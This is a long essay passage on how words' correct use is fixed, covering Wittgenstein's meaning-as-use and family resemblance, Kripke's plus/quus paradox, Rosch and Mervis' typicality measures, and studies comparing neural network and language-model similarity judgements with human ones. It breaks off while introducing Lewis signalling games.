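A parent who correctly predicts that a child will call the Japanese tea bowl a cup has answered the prediction question, but not the correctness question of whether the child should call it that. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death, gives an influential account of correctness in a series of numbered remarks. Many of the remarks are exchanges with an imagined objector, so readers still disagree about which opinions are his.

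The account combines three claims: people's use of a word fixes its meaning, overlapping resemblances extend the word to new cases, and shared training and correction keep its use consistent across people and over time. A person could accept one of these claims without the others. A lexicographer, for instance, could agree that use fixes meaning and still think every word has a strict definition that careful study of its use would reveal.

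### Meaning as use

The book opens with a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples". He opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart, and takes out one apple of that colour for each number as he counts to five. Wittgenstein raises the question of what "five" means and replies that only the use of the word was at issue. He then imagines a builder and an assistant whose whole language is "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls out a word, the assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call.

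These examples are arguments against the idea that a word gets its meaning by standing for something, such as an object or a mental picture. The meaning of a name can't be the person who bears it, because "Mr N. N. is dead" would then be meaningless once he had died. The meaning of "green" can't be a mental sample of the colour either, because the sample would need a particular shade and shape. A green rectangle could be a sample of its exact shade, of everything greenish, or of rectangles, depending on how the person uses it.

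Wittgenstein writes in §43 that for a large class of cases, though not for all, "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". Use includes how people teach the word, how they explain it, and how they respond when somebody gets it wrong. It covers more than the occasions on which people say the word, since people also say it by mistake. If the assistant brings a beam when the builder calls "slab" and the builder sends him back, the correction is part of the use of "slab". Wittgenstein points out that an observer can recognise some corrections, such as the correction of a slip of the tongue, without knowing the language.

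### Games and other families

Wittgenstein argues that things can share a name without all sharing a feature, though philosophers had often assumed otherwise. He asks his readers to check this for games. Many games have a winner, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win or lose. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of very different kinds, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. From one group of games to the next, some similarities disappear and others appear. He calls these similarities family resemblances because they are like those among relatives, some of whom share a build, others an eye colour or a way of walking.

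Wittgenstein also uses the example of numbers. People first used the word "number" for counting numbers and later extended it to fractions, negative numbers and others, each of which resembled something they already called a number. He compares this to spinning a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres and doesn't need any one fibre to run its whole length.

Wittgenstein calls it playing with words to say that all games have something in common because each has at least one feature from a long list. The list also doesn't help with new cases, since nobody can complete it before deciding which things are games.

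A concept of this kind has no boundary until somebody draws one, perhaps for a special purpose. People can use the concept without a boundary, just as they could measure in paces long before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres. Drawing a sharp boundary produces a related but different concept. The philosopher Bernard Suits, for example, proposed in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that to play a game is to attempt voluntarily to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This fits golf and chess well, but ring-a-ring-a-roses has no obvious obstacle, so the definition either excludes it or needs a generous reading of "obstacle".

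Suits' proposal is a reminder that failing to think of a common feature doesn't prove that none exists, so the claim that a word's uses lack one has to be argued separately for each word. But the more important part of Wittgenstein's claim, that people can use a word without a definition, holds even if Suits is right, because people taught, understood and corrected uses of "game" for centuries without his definition.

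### A measure of family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, turned the idea into something that psychologists could count. They gave each attribute a weight equal to the number of category members that have it. A member's score is the sum of the weights of its attributes:

*F*(*i*) = Σ *n*(*a*), summed over the attributes *a* of item *i*

where *n*(*a*) is the number of members with attribute *a*. The table applies this to five things that people call cups.

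| Item | Drunk from | Handle | Ceramic | Saucer | Disposable | Prize | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacup | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | | | 11 |
| Mug | 4 | 3 | 3 | | | | 10 |
| Tea bowl | 4 | | 3 | | | | 7 |
| Paper cup | 4 | | | | 1 | | 5 |
| Trophy | | 3 | | | | 1 | 4 |

None of the six attributes belongs to all five items. The paper cup and the trophy have no attribute in common, but each shares one with the teacup and the mug, which have the highest scores.

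Rosch and Mervis used six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with twenty items in each. They asked 400 psychology students to list attributes of one item from each category, with a minute and a half per item, so twenty students described each item. Two judges removed plainly false attributes. If an attribute listed for one item was plainly true of another, they credited it to that item too. Rosch and Mervis then compared the items' scores with other people's earlier ratings of how well each item fitted their idea of the category.

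The rank correlation between score and typicality ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Students listed about as many attributes for untypical items as for typical ones, but the attributes of typical items were more widely shared. Typical items therefore didn't score higher simply because students had more to say about them. The correlations hardly changed when Rosch and Mervis used the logarithms of the weights.

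Four of the six categories Rosch and Mervis studied had one attribute shared by all twenty items, and the other two had none. Even the shared attributes were often little use for defining the category. All the fruits had "you eat it" in common, for instance, but so do bread and cheese. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people still feel sure a common feature exists because they think of the most typical members. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Someone who hears "vehicle" may think of cars and buses but not of elevators and skates.

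Correlations for familiar words do not show whether resemblance makes an item typical, so in a further experiment students learned to sort meaningless strings of letters into two categories. One category contained strings such as JXPHM, XPHMQ and PHMQB, each of which differed from the next by one letter. The students never saw the strings in that order, and they saw each string with its letters scrambled. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the strings with the highest resemblance scores and 5.5 on those with the lowest, and later judged the high-scoring strings more typical. These differences disappeared when all the strings in a category had the same score.

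Resemblance to other categories also mattered. Students found a string harder to learn the more letters it shared with the opposing category. Cars in photographs seemed less typical the more attributes they shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (the correlation was −0.86).

This is good evidence that overlapping attributes shape people's sense of what is typical. It is weaker evidence about which things belong to a category, because Rosch and Mervis took the members as given. Suppose the tea bowl isn't yet on the list of cups. Among the other four items, three are for drinking from, three have handles and two are ceramic. The tea bowl then scores 3 + 2 = 5, and so does a teapot, which has a handle and is ceramic. English speakers don't hesitate to say that a teapot isn't a cup, so something besides the count must distinguish it from the tea bowl. The teapot's spout might, because jugs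 have spouts too, but the tea bowl also has much in common with soup bowls.

In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then repeated the task in a second session. They agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and many changed their minds between sessions.

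### How training holds a use steady

One can explain "game" by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are games. The learner then has to go on in the right way. In Wittgenstein's best-known example of someone who doesn't, a pupil has learnt to write 2, 4, 6, 8 when told to "add 2". He continues correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When told that he should be doing the same as before, he replies that he is.

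The teacher could give the pupil a further rule for how to read "add 2", but the pupil might misread that as well. Wittgenstein describes a table with words in one column and pictures in the other, which people normally read straight across but could also read diagonally. A diagram of arrows might show which way to read the table, but then people have to know how to read the arrows. In §198 he concludes that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

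Explanations still work, according to Wittgenstein, because people don't learn by interpretation alone. The teacher demonstrates and the pupil copies. The teacher then encourages him, holds him back, approves or shakes her head, until he continues as she does. Someone who has learnt this way follows a signpost without choosing among readings of it. If asked why, he can give a few reasons, and when those run out he can only say that this is what he does.

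Training explains what causes people to follow signposts, but that cause alone doesn't set a standard for following them correctly. Wittgenstein adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of doing so. Because of the custom, a walker can believe that he is following the sign and still be going the wrong way ("To think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule", §202).

The custom also depends on agreement in practice. Mathematicians rarely quarrel about whether someone has followed a rule, and people who measure the same table usually get about the same length. If their results varied wildly, what they were doing would not count as measuring.

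### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a far more radical argument from these remarks. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, because nobody has added more than finitely many numbers.) She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" she has always meant another function, quus:

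*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise

Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so the sums of someone who has only added numbers in that range fit both functions. Similarly, every emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic accepts that adding 68 and 57 gives 125. He questions whether the speaker meant addition by "plus", and he grants her a perfect memory of everything she has said, done and thought. To answer him, she has to find a fact that makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus, and that shows why, given what she meant, she ought to answer 125.

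Her past answers can't do this, because they fit both functions. She might say that she learnt a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But she has also used "count" only finitely many times, so perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles, in which case the result is 5. Any rule she cites for interpreting "count" will contain other words that she has used only finitely many times, just as the arrows beside Wittgenstein's table needed interpreting too.

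She could also cite a feeling or mental image she has when she adds, but she could have the same one if she meant quus. Plus is the simpler function, and simplicity can be a good reason to prefer one hypothesis about a fact to another, but Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact here. Finally, she might insist that meaning plus is a basic state of mind that nothing else explains. Kripke finds this mysterious, because a finite mind would have to contain the answers to infinitely many sums.

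If no fact made it true that she meant plus in the past, none can make it true now, because the same argument will apply tomorrow to today's use. The argument applies equally to "green", "table" and "cup", so the sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by any word. Kripke doesn't believe this conclusion. He takes it to show that something is wrong with the search for a fact that determines what someone means.

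### Would and should

Many philosophers have replied that the woman meant plus because she was disposed to give sums. Just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, she was disposed to answer 125 even if nobody ever asked. Her dispositions cover questions she was never asked, so they seem able to distinguish plus from quus even though her actual answers fit both.

Kripke objects that her dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before finishing reading them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for every pair of numbers she can add and gives 5 for all others. Her dispositions fit the new quus as well as they fit plus.

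People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she always forgets to carry, and so would answer 115 to 68 + 57. If her dispositions determine what she means, then 115 is the right answer to the question as she understands it, and she hasn't made a mistake. Restricting the account to what she would say under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and no errors, is circular, because ruling out errors requires already knowing which answers are right, and the dispositions were supposed to determine that. Including her dispositions to correct herself helps somewhat, since 115 can count as a slip if she would withdraw it on checking her work. This doesn't help with someone who would check and then defend 115.

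Kripke's most general objection is that how she would answer does not determine how she should answer. In his words, the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive". A complete account of her dispositions would predict her answer to every sum she could attempt, but it would not settle which answers are correct.

*Philosophical Investigations* makes a related distinction between reading a drawing of a machine as a rule for how its parts move and predicting what the actual machine will do. An engineer can work out every later position from the drawing, but a prediction has to allow for the possibility that the parts may bend, break or melt.

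Some philosophers, such as Anandi Hattiangadi, deny that meaning by itself creates obligations about what a speaker should say. A liar who calls a blue postbox green means the same by "green" as everyone else. What she says is false, but perhaps she ought to avoid it only because people ought to tell the truth. If these philosophers are right, the dispositional account does not have to explain an obligation, but it still has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers accept this requirement. The woman who never carries is therefore a harder case for the account than the slogan about what she should say.

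### The appeal to community agreement

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke stops looking for a fact about the individual and asks instead when people are entitled to say that someone means plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may say so if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Others will tell a pupil who answers 5 to 68 + 57 that she is wrong. If she keeps giving such answers, they will stop saying that she is adding.

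On this view, other people are needed because a person considered alone has nothing to check her answers against. Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever he has a certain private sensation. There would be no difference between his using "S" correctly and his merely thinking he had. Consulting his memory again wouldn't help, just as buying more copies of a newspaper wouldn't confirm its report.

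But communities make mistakes too. The English mathematician William Shanks published 707 decimal places of π in 1873. People accepted his figures until the 1940s, when D. F. Ferguson found they were wrong from the 528th place onwards. If the correct digits were those that people accepted, Shanks' digits would have been correct for seventy years and then become incorrect.

Kripke tried to avoid this consequence by denying that the right answer is by definition the one nearly everyone would give. He rejected that definition because it would be another dispositional account, based on a group's dispositions instead of one person's. His proposal covers only the conditions under which people may say that somebody means plus. This makes it less vulnerable, but it leaves open which answer is correct in cases where a whole community would go wrong.

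Wittgenstein's remarks suggest a better reply. In §242 he distinguishes agreement on a method of measurement from the results people get with it. Ferguson could show that Shanks was wrong because everyone, including the two of them, accepted the same mathematics. People had agreed on the method and still shared an error in the result. This reply works best for words with a settled method. It is less clear whether people who once called whales fish were making a mistake or were using "fish" for anything that swims in the sea.

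It is also doubtful that Wittgenstein held the view Kripke attributes to him. In §201, Wittgenstein does state the paradox that no rule can determine an action, since every action fits the rule on some interpretation. But in the same remark he calls this a misunderstanding and says that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. In §241, an imagined objector asks whether human agreement decides what is true, and Wittgenstein replies that people agree in their language and form of life, not in their opinions. Kripke anticipated this objection to his reading, describing the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke" and acknowledging that Wittgenstein might well not approve of how he had put it.

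Some readers doubt that the later Wittgenstein requires an actual community. In §199 he denies that a rule could be followed by only one person, only once. But in §243 he imagines people who speak only to themselves, and supposes that an explorer might be able to translate what they say. On the less demanding reading, following a rule takes a regular practice that other people *could* learn and check. A castaway who goes on adding up her stores would meet this condition, but the diarist who records a private sensation would not. Both readings require a difference between being right and seeming right, which the diarist lacks.

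### The trouble with similarity

Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", raised a separate problem in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). Any two things resemble each other in some respect. A teacup and a fire engine, for example, are both lighter than the moon. Counting shared properties doesn't make a teacup more like a mug than like a fire engine either, if every way of grouping things counts as a property. A teacup, a mug, a teapot and a fire engine form sixteen possible groups, including the empty one, and every pair is together in four of them. With *n* things, any two are together in 2^(*n*−2) groups.

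Chains of similar objects pose a problem for the claim that resemblance extends a word to new cases. A tea bowl resembles a cup, a soup bowl resembles a tea bowl, a washbasin resembles a soup bowl, and a bathtub resembles a washbasin. If overlapping similarities were enough, the word "cup" would apply to bathtubs, and longer chains could extend it to objects even less like cups.

One reply is that a purpose determines which properties count. Goodman himself uses the example of airport luggage, where the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about ownership and destination. Similarly, the tea bowl is like a cup and the trophy isn't if someone wants to drink tea, but the two are equally good for catching a drip. But people rarely have just one purpose, and they use "cup" in the same way for many of them, so purposes narrow the relevant properties without leaving only one set.

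Wittgenstein can also answer that he never relied on resemblance alone. The teacher who explains "game" by examples intends the pupil to take them in a particular way, and corrects him if he doesn't. In §225 Wittgenstein calls the uses of "rule" and "same" interwoven, since learning to follow a rule includes learning what counts as doing the same thing again. This answers Goodman's objection, but if the practice determines which resemblances count, resemblance explains much less about how the word extends than the image of the thread suggests. The claim about family resemblance then depends on the claim about training and correction.

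A third reply appeals to natural similarity. Rosch and Mervis argue that categories such as "chair" and "car" aren't arbitrary, because attributes in the world come in clusters. An object with a seat at knee height usually also has legs and a back, and people sit on it. Categories that follow these clusters are easier to tell apart than any others. This plausibly explains why people with different purposes so often group things the same way.

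However, their measurements don't by themselves refute Goodman. The students had a minute and a half per item, so they presumably wrote down what seemed worth mentioning, which would not include being lighter than the moon. The attribute lists therefore already reflect a human selection. Even if all people share that selection by nature, this mainly explains how they will classify. It bears on how they ought to classify only because people who saw no likeness in a word's examples could hardly begin to teach and correct its use. Of the replies, only the one from practice addresses correctness directly, and it seems to need natural similarity as a background condition.

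### Settled cases and open ones

Existing practice provides an answer for many new cases. No one may ever have added a particular pair of twelve-digit numbers, but everyone who has learnt to add can find the sum, and any other answer is a mistake. The answer doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the case beforehand. Wittgenstein imagines a man who asks someone to show the children a game and is dismayed to find them gambling with dice. The man can truthfully say he didn't mean that sort of game, even though he had never thought of dice.

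In other cases, the way people use a word doesn't settle whether it applies. Suppose that a chair vanishes as someone reaches for it, comes back a few moments later, feels solid, and then vanishes again. Wittgenstein asks whether anybody has rules that settle if such a thing is a chair. Nobody does, and nobody needs them to talk about ordinary chairs. Someone who insists that it really is a chair, or really isn't, is proposing a way to use the word, not reporting a fact about it that others overlooked.

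Disagreement alone doesn't show that a case is open. Two people who get different totals for a long bill also disagree, but they can check the addition, and one will concede. The students who couldn't agree about bookends had no comparable way to settle the question. We can still predict, perhaps quite reliably, how a given student will classify bookends, even if no answer is yet correct.

People decide an open case when a great deal depends on it. Rosch and Mervis' lists rank the tomato nineteenth in typicality among twenty fruits and twelfth among twenty vegetables. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the United States Supreme Court had to choose between the two categories because an import duty applied to vegetables but not to fruit. It ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for that purpose, since people eat them with dinner and not as dessert. The ruling did not change their botanical classification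 as fruit.

Such decisions also change the examples people use to judge new cases. Before people accept the tea bowl as a cup, a porcelain beaker without a handle scores 5, the same as the teapot. Afterwards, drinking has a weight of 4 and being ceramic a weight of 3, so the beaker scores 7 and the teapot 6.

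## How learned similarity compares with human similarity

The scores for the beaker and the teapot depend on a list of attributes that somebody chose before counting them. A neural network also extends a concept by resemblance, but its training, rather than a preset list, determines which properties count and how much.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network has two layers of weights with no non-linearity between them, and it must produce an item's properties when given the item's name.

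Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition splits a table of these facts into patterns, each with a strength *s*. The pattern common to all four items has a strength of 2.65, the contrast between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1.

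Let *a* be how much of a pattern the network has learned. If the weights start out small, *a* grows according to

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where τ sets the time scale. Growth is slow at first because each layer can learn a pattern only as far as the other layer already transmits it. It then speeds up and levels off at *s*. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon. In a network with only one layer, the factor 2*a* is missing and all the patterns finish at about the same time.

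Learning in this order produces temporary errors. When the network has learned only what all items share, its output for "flies" is 0.25 for every item, which is the average. Once it has learned the contrast between animals and plants, the output is 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon. The output reaches 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon only after the network has learned to tell them apart. The salmon's value rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0, even though the correct value in the training data was always 0.

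Rogers and McClelland (2000), in *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?*, had found such errors in a non-linear network that learned about 21 plants and animals. Most of the plants had leaves, and early in training the network represented all plants similarly. After 150 training examples showing that the pine has no leaves, the network still gave "has leaves" a high value for it. They compare this with a three-year-old in an earlier study who had decided that a metal figurine couldn't walk down a hill and said it had no feet, even when the experimenter pointed at them. The resemblance is suggestive, but the network and the child may have made similar mistakes for different reasons.

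### How a new fact spreads

Now suppose somebody teaches the linear network that the canary is warm-blooded, changing only the weights that lead to this new property. If *h*ᵢ is the canary's representation and *h*ⱼ another item's, the network's output for the other item is

*ŷ* = (*h*ⱼ · *h*ᵢ) / (*h*ᵢ · *h*ᵢ)

The table shows this value for the four items at three stages of training.

| What the network has learned | Canary | Salmon | Oak or rose |
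|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also animals versus plants | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| Also the differences within each group | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Early in training, the network generalises a fact about the canary to everything. Later it generalises the same fact to animals, and eventually it applies the fact mostly to the canary. Saxe and colleagues note that children's generalisations also tend to become more specific with age.

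Goodman objected that "similar" means little until someone specifies in which respect. Rogers and McClelland's network learned to vary the respect. It received an item together with a context, which indicated whether the question was about what the item is, what it can do or what it has. In the "can" context, the network represented all the plants in nearly the same way, because the only thing they can do is grow, but in the "is" context, which covers appearance, their representations were spread out. When the network learned a made-up property of the maple early in training, it extended the property to all plants. Later in training, how far it extended the property depended on the context in which it had learned it.

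The weight of a feature could also depend on an item's other features. In the training data, size distinguished trees from flowers, while brightness distinguished birds from fish. Rogers and McClelland then introduced four new objects that differed in size and brightness. The network grouped them by size if they had roots and by brightness if they had skin.

In another experiment, two networks learned the same facts, but one was trained mostly on questions about what items can do and the other mostly on questions about what they look like. Both eventually answered every question correctly, yet their representations grouped the items differently. The learned similarities therefore depended on how often each kind of fact came up in training, as well as on the facts themselves.

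### Choosing the odd one out

To compare learned similarity with human similarity, researchers often show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, which much later work builds on. They used 1.46 million choices by 5,301 online workers about pictures from THINGS, a collection that covers 1,854 object categories. For each set of three pictures, they found the two that a network represented most similarly and counted the third as the network's choice.

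Guessing would match a third of the human choices, and a perfect score isn't possible because people disagree. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, most people would pick the candelabra as the odd one out, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra. The researchers who collected the data estimated a ceiling of 67.22% from 1,000 sets of three with 25 responses each.

A network's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted its agreement with people (the correlation was 0.099). The form of the task doesn't explain this weak correlation, because scores did rise with ImageNet accuracy on a similar test that took its right answers from an image dataset's official groupings.

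Muttenthaler and colleagues then compared networks that differed in only one respect. How well ResNet-50 networks agreed with people varied widely with their loss. Networks of different designs trained with the same loss agreed with people about equally, although their ImageNet accuracies differed a lot. The number of weights made no difference. Among networks trained to match altered copies of a picture, agreement was better when the loss also pushed other pictures away. Training data mattered too, and the networks that agreed best with people were trained on captioned images or on a very large labelled collection.

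A network may represent the properties that people use but weight them differently. Suppose it represents shape and colour by one number each, with (1, 1) for a red cup, (1, −1) for a blue cup and (−1, 1) for a red bowl. The red cup is equally similar to the other two. Doubling the shape number makes the two cups the closest pair, and halving it makes the two red objects the closest pair. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation, which can reweight properties in this way, to some of the human choices and tested it on other objects. It raised agreement with people's choices considerably, and also improved agreement on two datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

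Even after this, the networks trained on the largest collections reached only 60–61.5%. A model fitted directly to the human choices reached about 64%, though it couldn't handle new pictures. Image-text networks trained on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion images scored about the same, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more images would close the gap.

The averages also hide differences between kinds of object. For example, networks trained on ImageNet did poorly on sports equipment, while networks trained on captioned images made almost no errors on sport-related sets of three where people strongly agreed. But before any reweighting, the networks trained on captioned images were among the worst on vehicles.

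### Human similarity as a training signal

Human similarity judgements might also serve as a training objective. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried this in three steps in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. First, they adjusted a large image-text network, the teacher, to predict the human choices in THINGS, including how divided people were. The adjusted teacher matched 61.7% of the choices. They then used it to label a huge number of new sets of three ImageNet pictures. Finally, they fine-tuned other networks to reproduce the teacher's similarities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

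A test of the result used new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels. Broad sets contained three things of very different kinds, fine sets contained three things of the same kind, and boundary sets tested where one category ends and another begins. The table gives the range across networks and how often one person's choice matched the majority of the others.

| Level | Before (%) | After (%) | One person and the majority (%) |
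|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The networks started out worst at broad similarity, and one ordinary classifier was barely above chance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also reports that vision models generally agree less with people's coarse judgements. This seems to contradict the finding that the linear network learned broad distinctions first.

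The training targets probably explain the difference. The canary and the salmon shared some of the properties that the linear network had to produce. With ordinary class labels, two breeds of dog have no more in common than a dog and a fire engine. If the classes are equally frequent, the labels give every contrast between classes the same strength, so broad groups can come only from what the pictures look like. In one classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. After fine-tuning on the teacher's similarities, the lizards were closer to other animals.

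The fine-tuned networks also did better on tasks other than picking the odd one out. With a single labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. One network's accuracy on photographs of pets rose to 2.7 times its level before fine-tuning. Accuracy also rose when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

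These comparisons are with the same networks before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from the teacher's original knowledge rather than from human judgements. The evidence about similarity is more direct. Muttenthaler and colleagues asked people about cases where a fine-tuned network and an unaligned one disagreed, and every participant sided with the fine-tuned network more often.

### Language models and human similarity

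In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open language models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 of these questions about 128 objects from THINGS. Studdiford and colleagues used the answers to calculate a thirty-dimensional map of the objects for each model, then measured how well each map matched one based on 4.7 million human choices.

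The strongest predictor of a good match with people was instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and suitable responses. Larger models also matched people better (a correlation of 0.45), but in an analysis that included all the models' characteristics together, size had no clear effect of its own, while layer width did. Since wider layers make a model larger, this doesn't show that size is irrelevant. In the same analysis, models trained on images as well as text matched people slightly less well, though few such models were available.

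Instruction tuning may have raised agreement with people partly by improving how the models answered, without changing how they represented the objects. A model that often fails to follow the question will produce a poor map even if its representations are good. Agreement with people rose with scores on a test of following instructions (a correlation of 0.68). All the evidence is correlational, as Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge, and separating the two effects would require training models that differ only in instruction tuning.

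More capable models did not always match human judgments better. In the revised paper, several open models much weaker than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed with people better than it did. fastText also did notably well, although it is a far smaller model that, like word2vec, assigns each word one fixed list of numbers. Much of people's sense of which objects are alike therefore seems recoverable from which words tend to appear near each other in text.

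### Typicality and compression

Rosch and Mervis' resemblance score takes a category's members as given. In the linear network, training finds the members and the relevant properties together. Saxe and colleagues define the typicality of item *i* for a contrast as

*v*ᵢ = (1 / *Ps*) Σ *u*ₘ*o*ₘᵢ, summed over the properties *m*

where *P* is the number of items, *s* the strength of the contrast, and *o*ₘᵢ the value of property *m* for item *i*. The weight *u*ₘ says how much the property matters to the contrast, and is itself an average over items, weighted by their typicality. For a contrast between birds and fish, a typical bird has many properties that matter for birds, and a property matters if typical birds have it.

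They also calculated when a network can find a category at all. Suppose that *K* items form a category with *L* characteristic properties, among *N* items and *M* properties in total. Each of these properties occurs with probability *p* in a member, while *q* is the background rate elsewhere. The category's coherence is

*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / *q*(1 − *q*)] × *KL* / √(*NM*)

and the network learns nothing of the category unless *C* exceeds 1. Take 1,000 items, 1,600 properties, *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1, which makes the first factor 1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. With 30 of each, the coherence is 0.71 and it can't. In the first category, a typical property belongs to only 16 of the 40 members. A network can thus learn a category from overlapping properties even if no property is common to all its members, much as Wittgenstein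 described for games.

It is less clear whether language models learn from text which objects people consider typical of a category. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found that the models of the time had difficulty acquiring human-like category knowledge from text alone. In Studdiford and colleagues' more recent models, typical objects matched the human map better than untypical ones. Words with several meanings matched it less well, so "cup" may be a poor match too. These results describe where the models place objects, and don't show whether the models would rank a mug above a tea bowl as an example of a cup.

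*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) claims a more basic difference, using 1,049 items in 34 categories for which people had rated membership and typicality. Categorising items compresses information. If eight pieces of crockery fall into two equal groups, naming a piece's group takes one bit instead of the three needed to name the exact piece, but it loses whatever distinguishes the pieces within the group. The paper reports that language models strike a mathematically "optimal" balance between brevity and lost detail, while human categories look inefficient. It suggests that people keep richer detail because they need it for flexible reasoning.

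That interpretation is plausible, but "optimal" depends on how one measures loss. If the measure leaves out whether a vessel is suitable for hot tea, a category that keeps this information will look wasteful. The result is therefore stronger evidence that models and people group items differently than it is that either grouping is better.

### Agreement between models

Models could agree with one another about which items are similar without agreeing with people. Saxe and colleagues proved that two linear networks trained on the same data must have the same similarities between items if both solve the task with the smallest possible weights, although their individual units may still respond quite differently. Networks that start from small random weights come close to this result. Networks that start from large weights can give identical answers but differ in which items they represent as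 similar.

Bangachev and colleagues, who trace agreement between models to a shared set of attributes, provide some evidence about larger networks. They compared each item's ten nearest neighbours across models. Subtracting a model's average representation from all its representations increased agreement for every pair of models, so some of the disagreement was a constant offset. Agreement was also higher when both models had learned from more data. Common words had more consistent neighbours than rare ones, even among nouns alone or among words that each model treats as a single token. The models had at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current ones.

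Two representations can give each image the same close neighbours and still differ in their broad arrangement, which is where vision models differed most from people. Networks with different objectives arranged the same images quite differently before Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned them on human-like similarities, and much more alike afterwards. Human judgements therefore supplied some common structure that the original objectives had not produced.

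### From similarity to extension

A network's representation influences how far it extends a new label, so agreement with people about similarity is some evidence that it will extend labels as they do. The improvement in accuracy with one labelled example per class supports this, because a network with so few examples must rely mostly on similarity. But accuracy did not improve in 8 of the 40 combinations.

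Networks can agree with people about familiar categories without agreeing about broad similarity. Before fine-tuning, ordinary classifiers matched people's choices at category boundaries almost as well as people matched one another, although some matched people's judgements of broad similarity very poorly. For example, a network can recognise lizards even if it places them nearer to plants than to dogs.

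A person and a network can agree about how similar objects are and still disagree about which ones belong to a concept. Given a teacup, a Japanese tea bowl and a soup bowl, both may pick the soup bowl as the odd one out. They then agree that the tea bowl is more like the teacup than the soup bowl is, but they may disagree about whether it is a cup. Even two classifiers built on the same representation can draw that boundary in different places. THINGS contains few such borderline cases, because its creators chose objects that people can easily name and picked a representative image for each.

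People also judged similarity without being told a purpose, and a single set of similarities can't reproduce groupings that change with the purpose. Muttenthaler and colleagues list this lack of context as a limit of their method, along with differences between individuals and cultures.

The fine-tuned networks matched the majority's broad judgements more often than individual people did, because their training had favoured the common answer. In an open case such as bookends, a network trained this way might predict the majority's answer better than any individual could, but that would not settle which answer is correct.

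## What networks learn when they use words with one another

The human similarity judgements stayed fixed whatever the networks did. In a signalling game, by contrast, two networks learn from each other. Neither starts with a code, and both earn a reward only when one acts correctly on the other's message. The correct meaning of a signal therefore depends on how the two networks come to use it.

### Two objects and two signals

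The American philosopher David Lewis introduced such games in *Convention* (1969), which explains conventions as solutions to recurring coordination problems. Suppose a sender sees a cup or a bowl, each half the time, and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees only the signal and picks one of the two objects. Both get 1 if the receiver picks the object the sender saw, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average payoff for each combination of fixed habits.

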